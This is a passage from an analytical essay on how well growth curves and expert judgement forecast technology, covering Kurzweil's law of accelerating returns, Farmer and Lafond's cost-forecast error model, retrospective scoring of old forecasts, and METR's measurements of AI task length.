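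AI could raise that capacity, and so shorten the life of a forecaster's list. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, whose 2018 model the same essay describes, doubt that it could do so indefinitely. A set of 266 ideas has about as many possible combinations, of any size, as the observable universe has atoms. The American patent office sorts inventions into more than 150,000 detailed classes, which can be combined in so many ways that the number has over 45,000 digits. AI may speed up invention for a while in fields where people can no longer search all the combinations but machines still can. The three economists argue that any field would eventually collect too many ideas for even a superintelligence to search every combination.

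## Can past growth curves show which technologies will take off?

Past growth curves can show roughly how fast a broad capability such as computing will improve, even when nobody knows which inventions will improve it. They seldom show which young technology will take off. But Kurzweil, who expects superhuman minds as firmly as Vinge did, argues that anyone who plots the right data can tell that the technologies that process information are the ones that will grow explosively.

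### Kurzweil's law, step by step

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) starts from positive feedback. People use the tools of one generation to make the next, so each improvement speeds up the one after it. Kurzweil notes that engineers designed the first computers on paper and now design them on other computers. Success also attracts money, which speeds up progress further.

Any one method can be improved only so far. In Kurzweil's example, manufacturers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer keep the vacuum inside. Progress with each method therefore follows an S-curve, but as it levels off, inventors turn to a different method and growth resumes. Kurzweil counts five methods of computing so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He plotted 49 machines from the twentieth century and found that the computing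 speed a dollar buys had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

His mathematical model has three quantities. V is the computing power that a dollar buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N is the money people spend on computing. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to N times V. Together these give

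V′/V = cN

where V′ is the rate at which V increases and c is a constant. If spending stays the same, V grows exponentially. If spending itself grows exponentially, so does the growth rate of V, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. It is superexponential but never reaches infinity.

In Kurzweil's model, doubling spending doubles the growth rate, which is too optimistic. Thorstad's semiconductor figures imply that companies needed about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 just to keep Moore's law steady. If spending had risen by as much, the growth rate in Kurzweil's equation would have been eighteen times higher.

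Kurzweil has narrowed the law over the years. In 2001 he applied it to all technology and to biological evolution. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he kept this broad claim but took his main evidence from information technologies. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) states the law for "information technologies like computing", which become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. Business Insider gives a similar version, in which the basic measures of information technology follow predictable exponential paths.

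The narrower law is easier to defend, but the set of technologies it covers can change. Kurzweil counts genetics as an information technology because biologists now read DNA as data, and he reports that the cost of sequencing a person's genome has fallen by about 99.997 percent since 2005. If a field counts as an information technology only once its costs start to fall sharply, forecasters can't use the law to predict which field will be next.

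### How a total can be smoother than its parts

Suppose the output of each method in a long series follows an S-curve. Each curve has a ceiling ten times higher than the one before and reaches its midpoint ten years later. Each method's output grows by about 65 percent a year at first. If the combined output is 100 in the year one method reaches its midpoint, it is about 270 five years later and 1,000 after ten years. The total keeps multiplying by ten every decade, even though each method eventually stops growing.

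This works only because each new method arrives on time. If one method comes ten years late and delays all its successors, the total doesn't even double in the first decade. S-curves alone therefore give no reason to expect a smooth total, because something also has to keep the replacements arriving on time.

Growth curves may be smooth because they combine the results of many independent efforts. If 100 research teams each have a 10 percent chance of a breakthrough in a given year, and their luck is independent, about ten will succeed, give or take three. With 10,000 teams, about 1,000 will succeed, give or take 30. A forecaster could then predict the total to within a few percent without knowing which teams would succeed. Kurzweil emphasizes this contrast between unpredictable individual efforts and a predictable total. Every point on his curves is the result of invention and competition,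 and he finds it remarkable that "chaotic processes result in such smooth and predictable exponential trends".

Randy Isaac, a research manager at IBM whom Kurzweil quotes, offered another explanation for Moore's law, which he called a set of industry expectations and goals. Chip makers knew what their rivals would sell in two years, and they hired enough engineers to match it. Kurzweil rejects this because computing had improved exponentially long before anyone stated Moore's law. But both explanations can be partly right, and under Isaac's, the curve would be a poor guide to technologies whose makers have no shared timetable.

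Kurzweil also tried to predict which computing method would come next. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019, and thought it obvious that three-dimensional circuits would follow. One candidate was circuits made of nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, which he called "still the best bet" in a heading in his 2005 book. In 2024 he still placed the successors to the transistor in the future. Computing had become far cheaper, as he expected, but nanotube circuits had not taken over.

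### Did computing stay on the curve?

Many of Kurzweil's individual predictions are hard to score, because in the judgement of IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* most have so many loopholes that they are nearly unfalsifiable. His growth equation is easier to check. The 2001 version gives the computing speed that $1,000 buys, in calculations per second, as 10 raised to the power

6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

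The equation gives a rise of about 220,000-fold in computing per dollar between 2005 and 2023. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar in 2023 bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation. By that measure, the equation's result was about 20 times too high.

The equation was wrong about both the pace of growth and its acceleration. It implies a doubling time of 13.6 months in 2005, shrinking to 10.9 months by 2023. The real doubling time averaged about sixteen months over that period, the figure Kurzweil also gives in 2024. If the equation's doubling time had stayed at 13.6 months, the forecast would still have been about five times too high. The acceleration Kurzweil expected multiplied that error by nearly four.

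The equation was much more accurate about dates. It predicted an 11,200-fold rise after fourteen years, and the real rise took about eighteen. Kurzweil defends his method similarly, arguing that even if his estimate of the brain's computing capacity is wrong by several factors of ten, the date when machines match it moves by relatively few years.

Computers' abilities have grown less smoothly than their speed. In October 2014, Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at MIT, thought it would take at least two decades to build a machine that could describe the content of an image. Google presented one the next month. In hindsight, cheaper computing helped make this possible, but curves of computing speed did not show that it would happen in 2014. Kurzweil himself wrote in 2001 that hardware as powerful as a brain was necessary but not sufficient for human-level AI.

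Ray Kurzweil's method still had one important success. In 1999, when many people in the field thought human-level AI was much farther off or impossible, he used the growth of computing to forecast it by 2029. A growth curve for one technology can give early warning about another that depends on it, especially when the first is what the second still lacks. For example, a camera maker could use falling memory prices to predict when digital photographs would become cheap to store, but not whether people would want to share them by phone.

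### Where the law conflicts with Vinge

Kurzweil extended his growth curves past the singularity, the point where Vinge thought forecasting must stop. In 2001 Kurzweil expected one cent to buy the computing power of the whole human race by about 2059, fourteen years after 2045, the date he later gave for the singularity. Vinge's argument implies that the curve reflects the choices of human engineers and investors, and that it provides little evidence about a world in which other minds make those choices.

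Kurzweil's best argument that acceleration might continue if machines take over invention from humans is that it continued through an earlier change, from natural selection to human invention. In his 2005 book he plotted the time between major events in the history of life and technology. The gap shrinks from two billion years, between the origin of life and the appearance of complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and the line continues through the change to human invention.

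Kurzweil knew readers might suspect him of picking convenient events, so he combined fifteen lists of milestones from other people and institutions, including the astronomer Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The physicist Theodore Modis grouped events from such lists into 28 clusters, and these still followed the line.

But a straight line can come from the way people make such lists. Suppose a writer chooses events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago because recent history seems richer. The gaps between them are 500, 250 and 125 years, each half as long as the one before, so the points make a perfect straight line on Kurzweil's graph. A writer in 1800 with the same habit would have drawn the same line, ending in 1800. Using fifteen lists doesn't remove the problem if all their makers knew the recent past best.

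Kurzweil's second answer is that the minds beyond the singularity will grow out of our own. In 2001 he thought people had enough power of abstraction to "make meaningful statements" about life after the singularity. In 2024 he was less sure, and wrote that nobody can say with confidence what life will be like then. That view is consistent with forecasting the price of computing. But a forecaster who knows how much computing a dollar will buy in 2059, but not what anyone will want it for, lacks most of the information needed to choose between technologies.

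### Why young curves mislead

Kurzweil tells a parable about a man whose lake has a few lily pads, which double in number every few days. When they cover less than 1 percent of the water, he thinks it safe to go on holiday. Seven doublings later they cover the whole lake and his fish are dead. Kurzweil concludes that exponential growth surprises people only if they do not follow its course. But the lily pads cannot double an eighth time, because there is no open water left. The owner could have predicted both the explosion and its end, because he could see how big the lake was.

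Technology forecasters often can't tell where growth will level off. Suppose two technologies start at 1 and grow at the same rate, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 10,000. The table compares them with an exponential that has no ceiling.

| No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 91 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 909 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 5,000 |
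| 100,000 | 990 | 9,091 |

When the unlimited exponential stands at 100, the other two stand at 91 and 99. A 10 percent measurement error could hide the difference between 91 and 99, even though one technology eventually grows ten times as large as the other. In theory, growth rates give an earlier clue, because the first technology's rate has already fallen by 9 percent and the second's by only 1 percent. But real growth rates often vary by more than that from one year to the next.

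Extending early growth curves can even lead a forecaster to pick the wrong technology. If the technology with the lower ceiling grows 10 percent faster at first, it is at 137 when its rival is at 99, but only at 666 when the rival reaches 909.

Kurzweil's success stories are more convincing as evidence that growth curves can predict how large a technology will become than as evidence that they can predict which technologies will take off. In 1990, he recalls, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and some expected the rest to take a century. If their yearly output had doubled every year, the work would have taken a little over thirteen years, and the project did finish within its planned fifteen. The Internet had tens of thousands of connected computers in the mid-1980s, and annual doubling implied tens of millions a decade later.

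Someone in the 1980s who wanted to forecast the Internet's growth from its past curve would first have had to choose the Internet over other networks. France's Minitel, a telephone-based network for looking up information and buying things, had reached millions of French homes by the end of that decade, when the Internet linked only about a hundred thousand computers. Minitel looked like the technology that had taken off, but it closed in 2012.

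Modis, whose milestones Kurzweil used, argues that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential and that an S-curve fits real growth better. Kurzweil often refers to the "knee" of an exponential, the point where growth becomes noticeable and then explosive. Modis replies that if growth follows an S-curve, a quantity at its knee will grow only by another factor of about 100.

Modis was right to distrust the "knee" of an exponential curve, the point where growth supposedly turns steep. An exponential grows by the same percentage every year, so it has no such point. On an ordinary graph, the bend seems to come where the curve first rises visibly above the axis, and extending the graph by ten years moves it. People living through exponential growth could therefore claim to be at the knee in any decade. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was just reaching the knee, and in 2024 that we had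 entered the steep part in the early 2020s.

However, Modis's factor of 100 underestimated the growth of computing. If 2005 was the knee, computing power per dollar has since grown more than a hundred times further than his rule allowed.

### Can new methods restart growth?

Kurzweil and Modis agree that each method levels off, but they disagree about whether the total does too. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy limit how much computing is possible, but he calculates that we will not get near that limit this century.

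American oil production gives some support both to the view that growth ends as a resource runs out and to the view that new methods restart it. Yearly output peaked in 1970 and fell for most of the next four decades, as it would if the oil were running out. Then companies learned to extract oil from shale at scale, and in 2018 output passed its old peak. But a forecaster who had expected a new method to arrive in time to prevent the decline would have been wrong for nearly forty years.

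New methods can also arrive in bursts. The cost of sequencing a genome fell nearly a thousandfold between 2007 and 2011, when new machines spread, but only about twentyfold over the next ten years. Anyone extending the curve from the first four years would have predicted that sequencing would be almost free by 2015.

In many fields, no replacement has kept growth going. A commenter on *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, an online discussion of the book, complained that schoolchildren were still using the same model of graphing calculator a dozen years after it had seemed the start of something great. The commenter suspected that without Moore's law and its effects, the rest of technology would look nothing like an exponential. Various branches would speed up for a time and then stall or go backwards. One calculator is slight evidence, but Kurzweil's case is weak on this point because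 his best graphs mostly show fields that chips helped to improve, so they don't independently confirm a general law.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil replies that adding more machines to his graphs makes the trends clearer, and asks whether anyone thinks a calculator from 1901 could compete with a computer from 2001. His reply answers the objection about which computers he chose, but doesn't explain why he chose computers rather than another technology.

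### Choosing what to measure

The shape of an S-curve gives a reason to expect the pattern that Chislenko saw in past forecasts, in which observers fix on whichever quantity is about to peak. If x is the present level, K the ceiling and r the initial growth rate, the amount added each year is

rx(1 − x/K)

When a technology follows a logistic curve, its yearly additions are largest when its size, x, is exactly half of its ceiling, K. A technology probably attracts the most attention when it is adding the most new users, machines or miles. By then it has only one doubling left, and its percentage growth has already fallen to half the original rate.

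The American historian Henry Adams made an early forecast of this kind. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how he formulated a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the growth of coal output and later extended it to human thought. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams estimated that the power people obtained from coal had doubled about every ten years since 1840. At that rate, it would have grown almost 6,000-fold between 1900 and 2025. The world now mines only about ten times as much coal as in 1900, and gains in engine efficiency are far too small to make up the difference.

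Adams was partly right, since technology did transform the century after he wrote. But his coal curve could not be used to identify the technologies involved, such as aircraft, antibiotics and computers. Fisher and Severini recount that Vinge, similarly, was more certain in 1983 that the singularity would come than of the technical process that would bring it about.

Chislenko's argument looks weaker as a forecast about computing. In 1998 he counted computer memory and speed as the latest fashion, and computing has since improved by far more than a few doublings. His argument is a reason to check for a ceiling, but it can't show that one is near. It also covers only quantities that people already watch, so it doesn't help find the next one to watch.

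Fisher and Severini conclude that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is more about history and how technology changes than about the technology itself. They call the two sides transformationalists and skeptics. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil treats his law as proof that the singularity is inevitable, so Fisher and Severini place him among the strong transformationalists. Others, such as Bostrom, consider a transformation likely but not certain, because it requires present trends to continue and superintelligence to be feasible.

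The table of S-curves shows that two people can look at the same early data and reasonably expect final levels ten times apart, depending on which past technologies they have in mind. But experts who understand a technology's limits can sometimes identify a ceiling that a historian could not find from the growth curve alone. For example, engineers knew that transistors could not become smaller than atoms long before sales figures showed any slowdown.

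### How fast is AI improving?

AI is now the technology whose growth curve people most want to extend. The research organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) estimated that this length doubles every 207 days. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) used a revised set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024.

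Most of the gap comes from the choice of years. With the revised tasks, METR's doubling time is about 196 days over the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Progress may really have sped up, or the latest models may be part of a burst like the one in genome sequencing. The third column below starts from METR's January figure of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

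| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Task length in November 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 207 days | about 12-fold | about 60 hours |
| 131 days | about 48-fold | about 250 hours |
| 89 days | about 300-fold | about 1,600 hours |

AI would complete tasks that take a week and a half of full-time work at the slowest rate, and about nine months at the fastest. Later estimates from other organisations cluster around four months per doubling, close to the middle row. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. That is about a month of progress at the fastest rate, so the forecast depends far more on the doubling time than on the correction.

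Nobody was tracking AI by task length in 2019. Kwa and colleagues calculated the early figures later by testing old models, after newer ones had made the question interesting. The curve is useful for asking how far AI will go, but it could not have helped anyone pick AI out from other technologies in 2019. It also does not show which industries AI will change first, since most of METR's tasks involve software.

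METR's curve may soon flatten even if AI models keep improving, because its test tasks are too short. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Until METR has enough longer tasks, a flat curve won't show whether models have stopped improving.

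## How much less accurate do technology forecasts become with distance?

Technology forecasts lose accuracy gradually with distance, and researchers have not found a point at which they suddenly fail. For the cost of an existing technology such as solar modules, past experience suggests that forecasts are typically off by a factor of about two at ten years and three at twenty. Forecasts based on people's judgement also get worse, but vague wording and generous scoring make it hard to tell by how much. Predicting which technology will take off is a separate problem, and forecasters have got it wrong even three years ahead.

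### Extending a cost trend

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) measures how forecast accuracy changes with distance. Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to polyester and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. From each possible starting year, they used only the six years of data up to that point to forecast costs up to twenty years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

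In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. Solar modules, for example, became about 10 percent cheaper in an average year, 22 percent cheaper in a fairly good one and 5 percent more expensive in a fairly bad one. The shocks don't automatically cancel out, because each year's change starts from the previous year's cost.

The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and extends that average h years ahead. Let E be the error in the logarithm of the cost, and K the usual size of a yearly shock, estimated from the same m years. The average value of E² is then

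K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

The h inside the last bracket comes from new shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The h²/m comes from error in the estimated average rate, since an error of 1 percent a year grows to about 10 percent in ten years. A longer record makes this second term smaller. With six years of costs, which give five yearly changes (m = 5), the two terms are equal at five years, and by twenty years the second makes up four fifths of the total. With the same record, doubling the distance from ten years to twenty raises the typical error by about 80 percent.

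The actual errors grew with distance at about the rate the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the gap to shocks that partly carry over from one year to the next, so good and bad years tend to cluster. They set the carry-over at 0.63 because that value closely matched the errors, but the cost records themselves suggest about 0.25. Their evidence is therefore stronger on how fast errors grow with distance than on how large they are.

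Nagy, Farmer and colleagues had tested six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies in 2013. The best was Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. A generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, came close behind. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their finding that the square root of the logarithmic error grew in a straight line with distance, by about 2.5 percent a year. If the error starts near zero, doubling the distance multiplies the error by about four, a much steeper increase than Farmer and Lafond found. This is partly because Nagy and colleagues drew a trend line through all the past costs, while Farmer and Lafond started each forecast from the latest cost, which made short forecasts more accurate.

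Knowing how much of a technology people will make usually improves a forecast only a little. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from Moore's law, which uses time, with forecasts from Wright's law, which uses cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, both erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Production usually grows roughly exponentially, so the two laws often give nearly the same forecast.

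Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond found that a technology whose cost falls 5 percent a year typically has yearly shocks of about 6 percent, while one that improves ten times as fast has shocks about seven times as large. Forecast errors at a given distance are therefore largest for the technologies most likely to grow explosively. But the errors are no larger than for slow technologies when measured relative to how much the technology improves. This agrees with the earlier calculation for exponential growth, in which the error depended on how much a quantity had grown.

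The sample makes forecasting look easier than it is. Farmer and Lafond used the whole record, including years their imaginary forecasters hadn't reached, to judge which technologies were improving. This excluded nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen, as well as crude oil and maize. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known to exclude nuclear power, and American forecasts of its cost were too low by about a factor of three for decades. Chemicals also make up nearly three quarters of the 53 technologies, mainly because the Boston Consulting Group published a book of chemical prices in 1972.

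### Solar power and a cheaper rival

Farmer and Lafond applied their method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. They imagined a rival that cost a third as much and, like coal, had no trend in its cost. The table below is based on their formulas and the assumption that the rival's cost is as erratic as solar's. The typical error is one standard deviation in either direction.

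| Years ahead | Middle forecast for solar, per watt | Typical error | Chance that solar is cheaper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $0.74 | a factor of 1.2 | nearly 0% |
| 5 | $0.50 | a factor of 1.6 | 18% |
| 10 | $0.30 | a factor of 2.1 | 46% |
| 20 | $0.11 | a factor of 3.2 | 71% |
| 50 | about half a cent | a factor of 10 | 88% |

The two middle forecasts cross after about eleven years, in 2024, when it is hardest to tell which technology will be cheaper. A forecaster who picked the rival as cheaper one year ahead would almost certainly be right. Picking solar fifty years ahead would have an 88 percent chance of being right, even though the forecaster would have very little idea what either technology would cost.

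The last row assumes that each technology keeps its own average rate of improvement, which nobody has tested at such a distance. If the rates drift, the chance of naming the leader eventually falls toward 50 percent. Farmer and Lafond's squared forecast errors grew no faster with distance than the formula allows, up to twenty years, which suggests that the rates in their sample did not drift a great deal over that period. Their records are too short to show a slower drift that takes fifty years to matter.

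The method also forecasts only cost. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth in solar energy's use to 20 percent of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They compared this with an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency, in which solar modules generate 16 percent of electricity in 2050. Solar power now supplies roughly a tenth of the world's electricity and a much smaller share of its energy, so the extrapolation will fail next year. The agency's scenario will probably prove far too low. Meanwhile, modules became cheaper than the middle forecast, so a forecaster could have underestimated the fall in price and still greatly overestimated how much solar energy the world would use.

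*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends, describes a 2021 comparison of expert estimates with Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. Costs tended to fall faster than either the experts or the formulas predicted. But in Farmer and Lafond's wider sample, costs fell slightly more slowly than the longest-range forecasts predicted. Neither error is common enough for a forecaster to correct for it in advance.

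### When forecasters use judgement

Most technology forecasts are statements that something will exist by a certain date, so someone has to judge whether each came true. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a large study of such judgments, which the engineer Carie Mullins wrote up for the US Department of Defense in 2012. Her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Short-term forecasts came true on time more often than medium-term and long-term ones.

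The same research group tested nine features of a forecast, including its subject and where it appeared, and found that only the method and the distance made a statistically significant difference to its success (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*). Experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, while forecasts from numerical trends were the most accurate about timing. This suggests forecasting explosive growth by asking experts what is possible and using numerical trends to estimate the date.

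A follow-up study seems to contradict the finding about distance. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) scored 423 forecasts about technology, population, the economy and other subjects, all looking at least ten years ahead. The success rate was 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at eleven to twenty, and 37 percent beyond twenty. Mullins concluded that forecasts were no more accurate at one distance than at another.

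The scoring rule largely explains this result. A forecast counted as a success if its predicted date was off by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. Equal success rates mean that errors in years grew roughly in proportion to distance.

Mullins also compared the forecasts with random guesses. Assuming that events could happen at any time in a 59-year span, she calculated that guesses would succeed 21 percent of the time on average. But on the same assumption, a guess ten years ahead has a six-year window and succeeds about 10 percent of the time, while a guess thirty years ahead has an eighteen-year window and succeeds about 31 percent. The real forecasts did more than three times as well as chance at ten years, and only a little better than chance beyond twenty. This comparison is rough, because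 some events never happen, but it fits the 2012 study better than a flat success rate does.

Mullins's comparison of methods is also weak because 60 of the 61 forecasts she classed as expert opinion came from one report, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer wrote at the RAND Corporation in 1964. Ten of those 60 succeeded. The low success rate could be due to a problem with asking experts or with that particular report.

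Many old forecasts are also too vague to score fairly. Gordon and Helmer's report predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives another forecast from 1964, that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A chess computer might or might not count. Forecasters also rarely wrote down how confident they were. Being right half the time is a good result for predictions made with 50 percent confidence but a bad one at 90 percent.

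### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a policy research centre, listed one hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Open Philanthropy reports that they expected about 90 to 95 percent of these to come about, and that about 45 percent did.

Accuracy varied widely between fields. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel of specialists to score Kahn and Wiener's list. They judged about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communications correct, but not much more than half in any other field. Kahn and Wiener correctly predicted two-way pocket phones and home computers linked to the outside world, but they also predicted programmed dreams and artificial moons to light up large areas at night.

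All these forecasts looked the same distance ahead, so distance can't explain the difference. Albright credits the steady, long-lasting improvement of the technologies underlying computing. As chips became cheaper, more people could afford to experiment with them, and the new uses they found paid for more improvement. This positive feedback made the computing forecasts more reliable, the opposite of its effect in Arthur's contest between two technologies. Kahn and Wiener only had to predict a capability that cheaper chips would make possible, not which company or design would win, much as Cayley predicted flight without having an engine.

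But computing, the field whose forecasts did well, was also the one that grew explosively, and the panel knew this when it scored the list. A reader in 1967 with no reason to trust the computing forecasts more than the others would have found pocket phones and artificial moons both listed as "very likely".

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, which assessed predictions from the 1990s about weapons and equipment of around 2020, also found that accuracy depended on the field. It differed greatly between technologies for gathering and processing information and those meant to have physical effects. *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, a War on the Rocks article by one of the study's two authors, argues that long-range forecasts are accurate enough to guide military research. It also cites a combined measure of the performance of guns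 and similar weapons that has grown steadily for 700 years. Such a smooth curve can help forecast how well the next weapon will perform, but the designers of each weapon still had to work out what it would be.

### Kurzweil's record at ten and twenty years

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* has one chapter on 2009 and another on 2019, which allows a rare comparison of one forecaster at two distances. Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 86 percent of them correct or essentially correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong divided the same chapter into 172 statements and recruited volunteers, who rated a little over half of them true or weakly true. Alex Knapp, a writer at Forbes, examined a dozen of the predictions and found most of them inaccurate.

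Such gaps are possible because the scorers had to decide what counts as success. Kurzweil scores higher if a prediction counts as correct once a product exists than if ordinary people must also use it. He also had an obvious interest in the result, so the volunteers' scores deserve more trust than his, though the volunteers also had to interpret loosely worded claims.

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019. The volunteers rated only about a quarter true or weakly true, and more than half outright false. By the fairest scoring available, Kurzweil's success rate roughly halved when the forecast distance grew from ten years to twenty.

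Distance may not fully explain the drop in accuracy, because Kurzweil's claims about 2019 were also bolder. Some were just too early. He expected people to begin having relationships with automated personalities, as companions and teachers, which few people did in 2019 but many chatbot users do today. Such a prediction fails when judged by its deadline, and the timing error matters in practice, since an investor who needed those customers in 2019 would have lost money.

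### Can anyone pick the technology in advance?

Farmer and Lafond knew which technologies to follow, whereas Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2021) tried to estimate rates of improvement for nearly every technology in the American patent system, including those with no record of cost or performance. They sorted patents into 1,757 fields and measured how central each field's patents were in the citation network. They then used fields with known rates of improvement to convert this measure into an estimate of each field's yearly percentage improvement.

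Estimated rates of improvement range from about 2 percent a year to more than 200 percent, and over 80 percent of the fields fall below 25 percent. The fastest fields are mostly in computing and communications. Rapid improvement is therefore unusual, and a forecaster who knows nothing about a field should expect it to improve slowly. Forecasters could also use the method to identify a fast-improving field before anyone has measured its costs, which they can't do with a growth curve.

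A technology that improves quickly can still lose to one that people find more useful, as happened to many Internet companies. The method also leaves out technologies that have not yet been invented, because a field needs patents to appear in the network. The most useful test would be to record today's ranking and compare it with the technologies that grow over the next twenty years.

Technologies also sometimes jump far ahead of their trends. AI Impacts, a research group, searched history for such jumps and found ten clear cases in which some measure advanced further than it would have in a century at its earlier rate, plus another 53 that were smaller or less certain. The first atomic bombs released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. No curve fitted to chemical explosives would have predicted this, but physicists who knew about nuclear fission did expect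 something like it.

These numbers can't be read as the odds of a jump, because the researchers looked for cases and followed up other people's suggestions, so they examined more promising candidates than a random sample would contain. Farmer and Lafond's errors give a better idea of the usual risk, because they include every sudden change in their series. Some of those trends broke, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless. However, their cost records begin only once a technology is on sale, so they leave out jumps like the one from gunpowder to fission, which came from a technology that was not on sale.

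### Too cautious about AI, too hopeful about hydrogen

Recent forecasts of AI went wrong over much shorter periods. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to human survival for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions about world events. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and the specialists 8.6 percent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did so in July 2025. When the institute scored the questions that had come due that year, it found that both groups had also expected slower progress on several standard tests of AI than occurred.

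The same participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected cheaper hydrogen from renewable electricity, and more machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air, than the world had by 2024. Someone who used their forecasts to predict where explosive progress would occur would have given too little weight to AI and too much to hydrogen. Applying the same correction to every technology, such as expecting each to arrive sooner, would have improved the AI forecasts and made the others worse.

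In 2026 the institute reported that recent test results suggested the median expert on a newer panel was also substantially underestimating AI progress. These forecasts cover only a few tests in one field, which was chosen because people already thought it might move quickly. Even accurate forecasts on these tests would not mean that the panel could have picked AI out of all the world's technologies in 2010.

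### Errors over the same distance, decade after decade

Farmer and Lafond's formula produces errors that grow as forecasts extend further ahead, even when the rate of improvement and the size of the shocks are constant. It would have done so in any century, so growing errors are not evidence of a coming singularity.

If technological change were accelerating, ten-year forecasts should have become less accurate from one decade to the next, because each decade would bring more change than the last. Farmer and Lafond's comparison of slow and fast technologies suggests that if a technology's rate of improvement doubled from 10 to 20 percent a year, and its shocks grew accordingly, the typical error at ten years would rise by about 80 percent. An increase of that size across many technologies should be visible in the record of past forecasts.

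No published study appears to have made this comparison properly. The closest evidence comes from Farmer and Lafond's experiment with longer records. Their forecasts improved when they used up to sixteen yearly changes instead of four, about as much as expected if each technology's average rate had stayed the same. If rates had been rising strongly, the older figures would have been out of date and helped less. Costs would also have fallen faster than forecast, but at the longest distances they fell slightly more slowly. Both results count against widespread acceleration within the technologies in the sample. However, Farmer and Lafond pooled forecasts from different decades, and nearly three quarters of the technologies were chemicals, many with records that stop around 1972.

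In Mullins's second study, about 30 percent of the forecasts from 1960s documents succeeded, compared with 37 percent from the 1970s and 38 percent from later documents, so accuracy does not seem to have fallen. However, most of these forecasts were for the year 2000, so the later ones generally looked less far ahead. They also include many about population, and Gordon and Helmer's poor results pull down the figure for the 1960s. The comparison is too rough to show whether accuracy fell.

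The annual State of AI Report always forecasts AI over the same distance, the following twelve months. Its publisher has made a few predictions each year since 2018, and of the 59 it has graded, it counts 53 percent as correct. That is only about seven a year, so even if the success rate had fallen from 60 percent in the earlier half to 45 percent in the later half, luck alone could produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. The publisher also grades its own predictions. It writes new ones each year, and if these became more ambitious as AI improved, the success rate could fall even if AI had become no harder to predict.

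The one-year limit adds another difficulty. In 2023 the publisher predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. A year later it marked this as a miss, and State of AI Report now describes the prediction as overtaken by events. In an accelerating field, predictions that are slightly too early should miss by less time as the years pass. More of them could then come true within the year, so counting hits could make forecasting look easier even as it becomes harder to say how far the technology will go.

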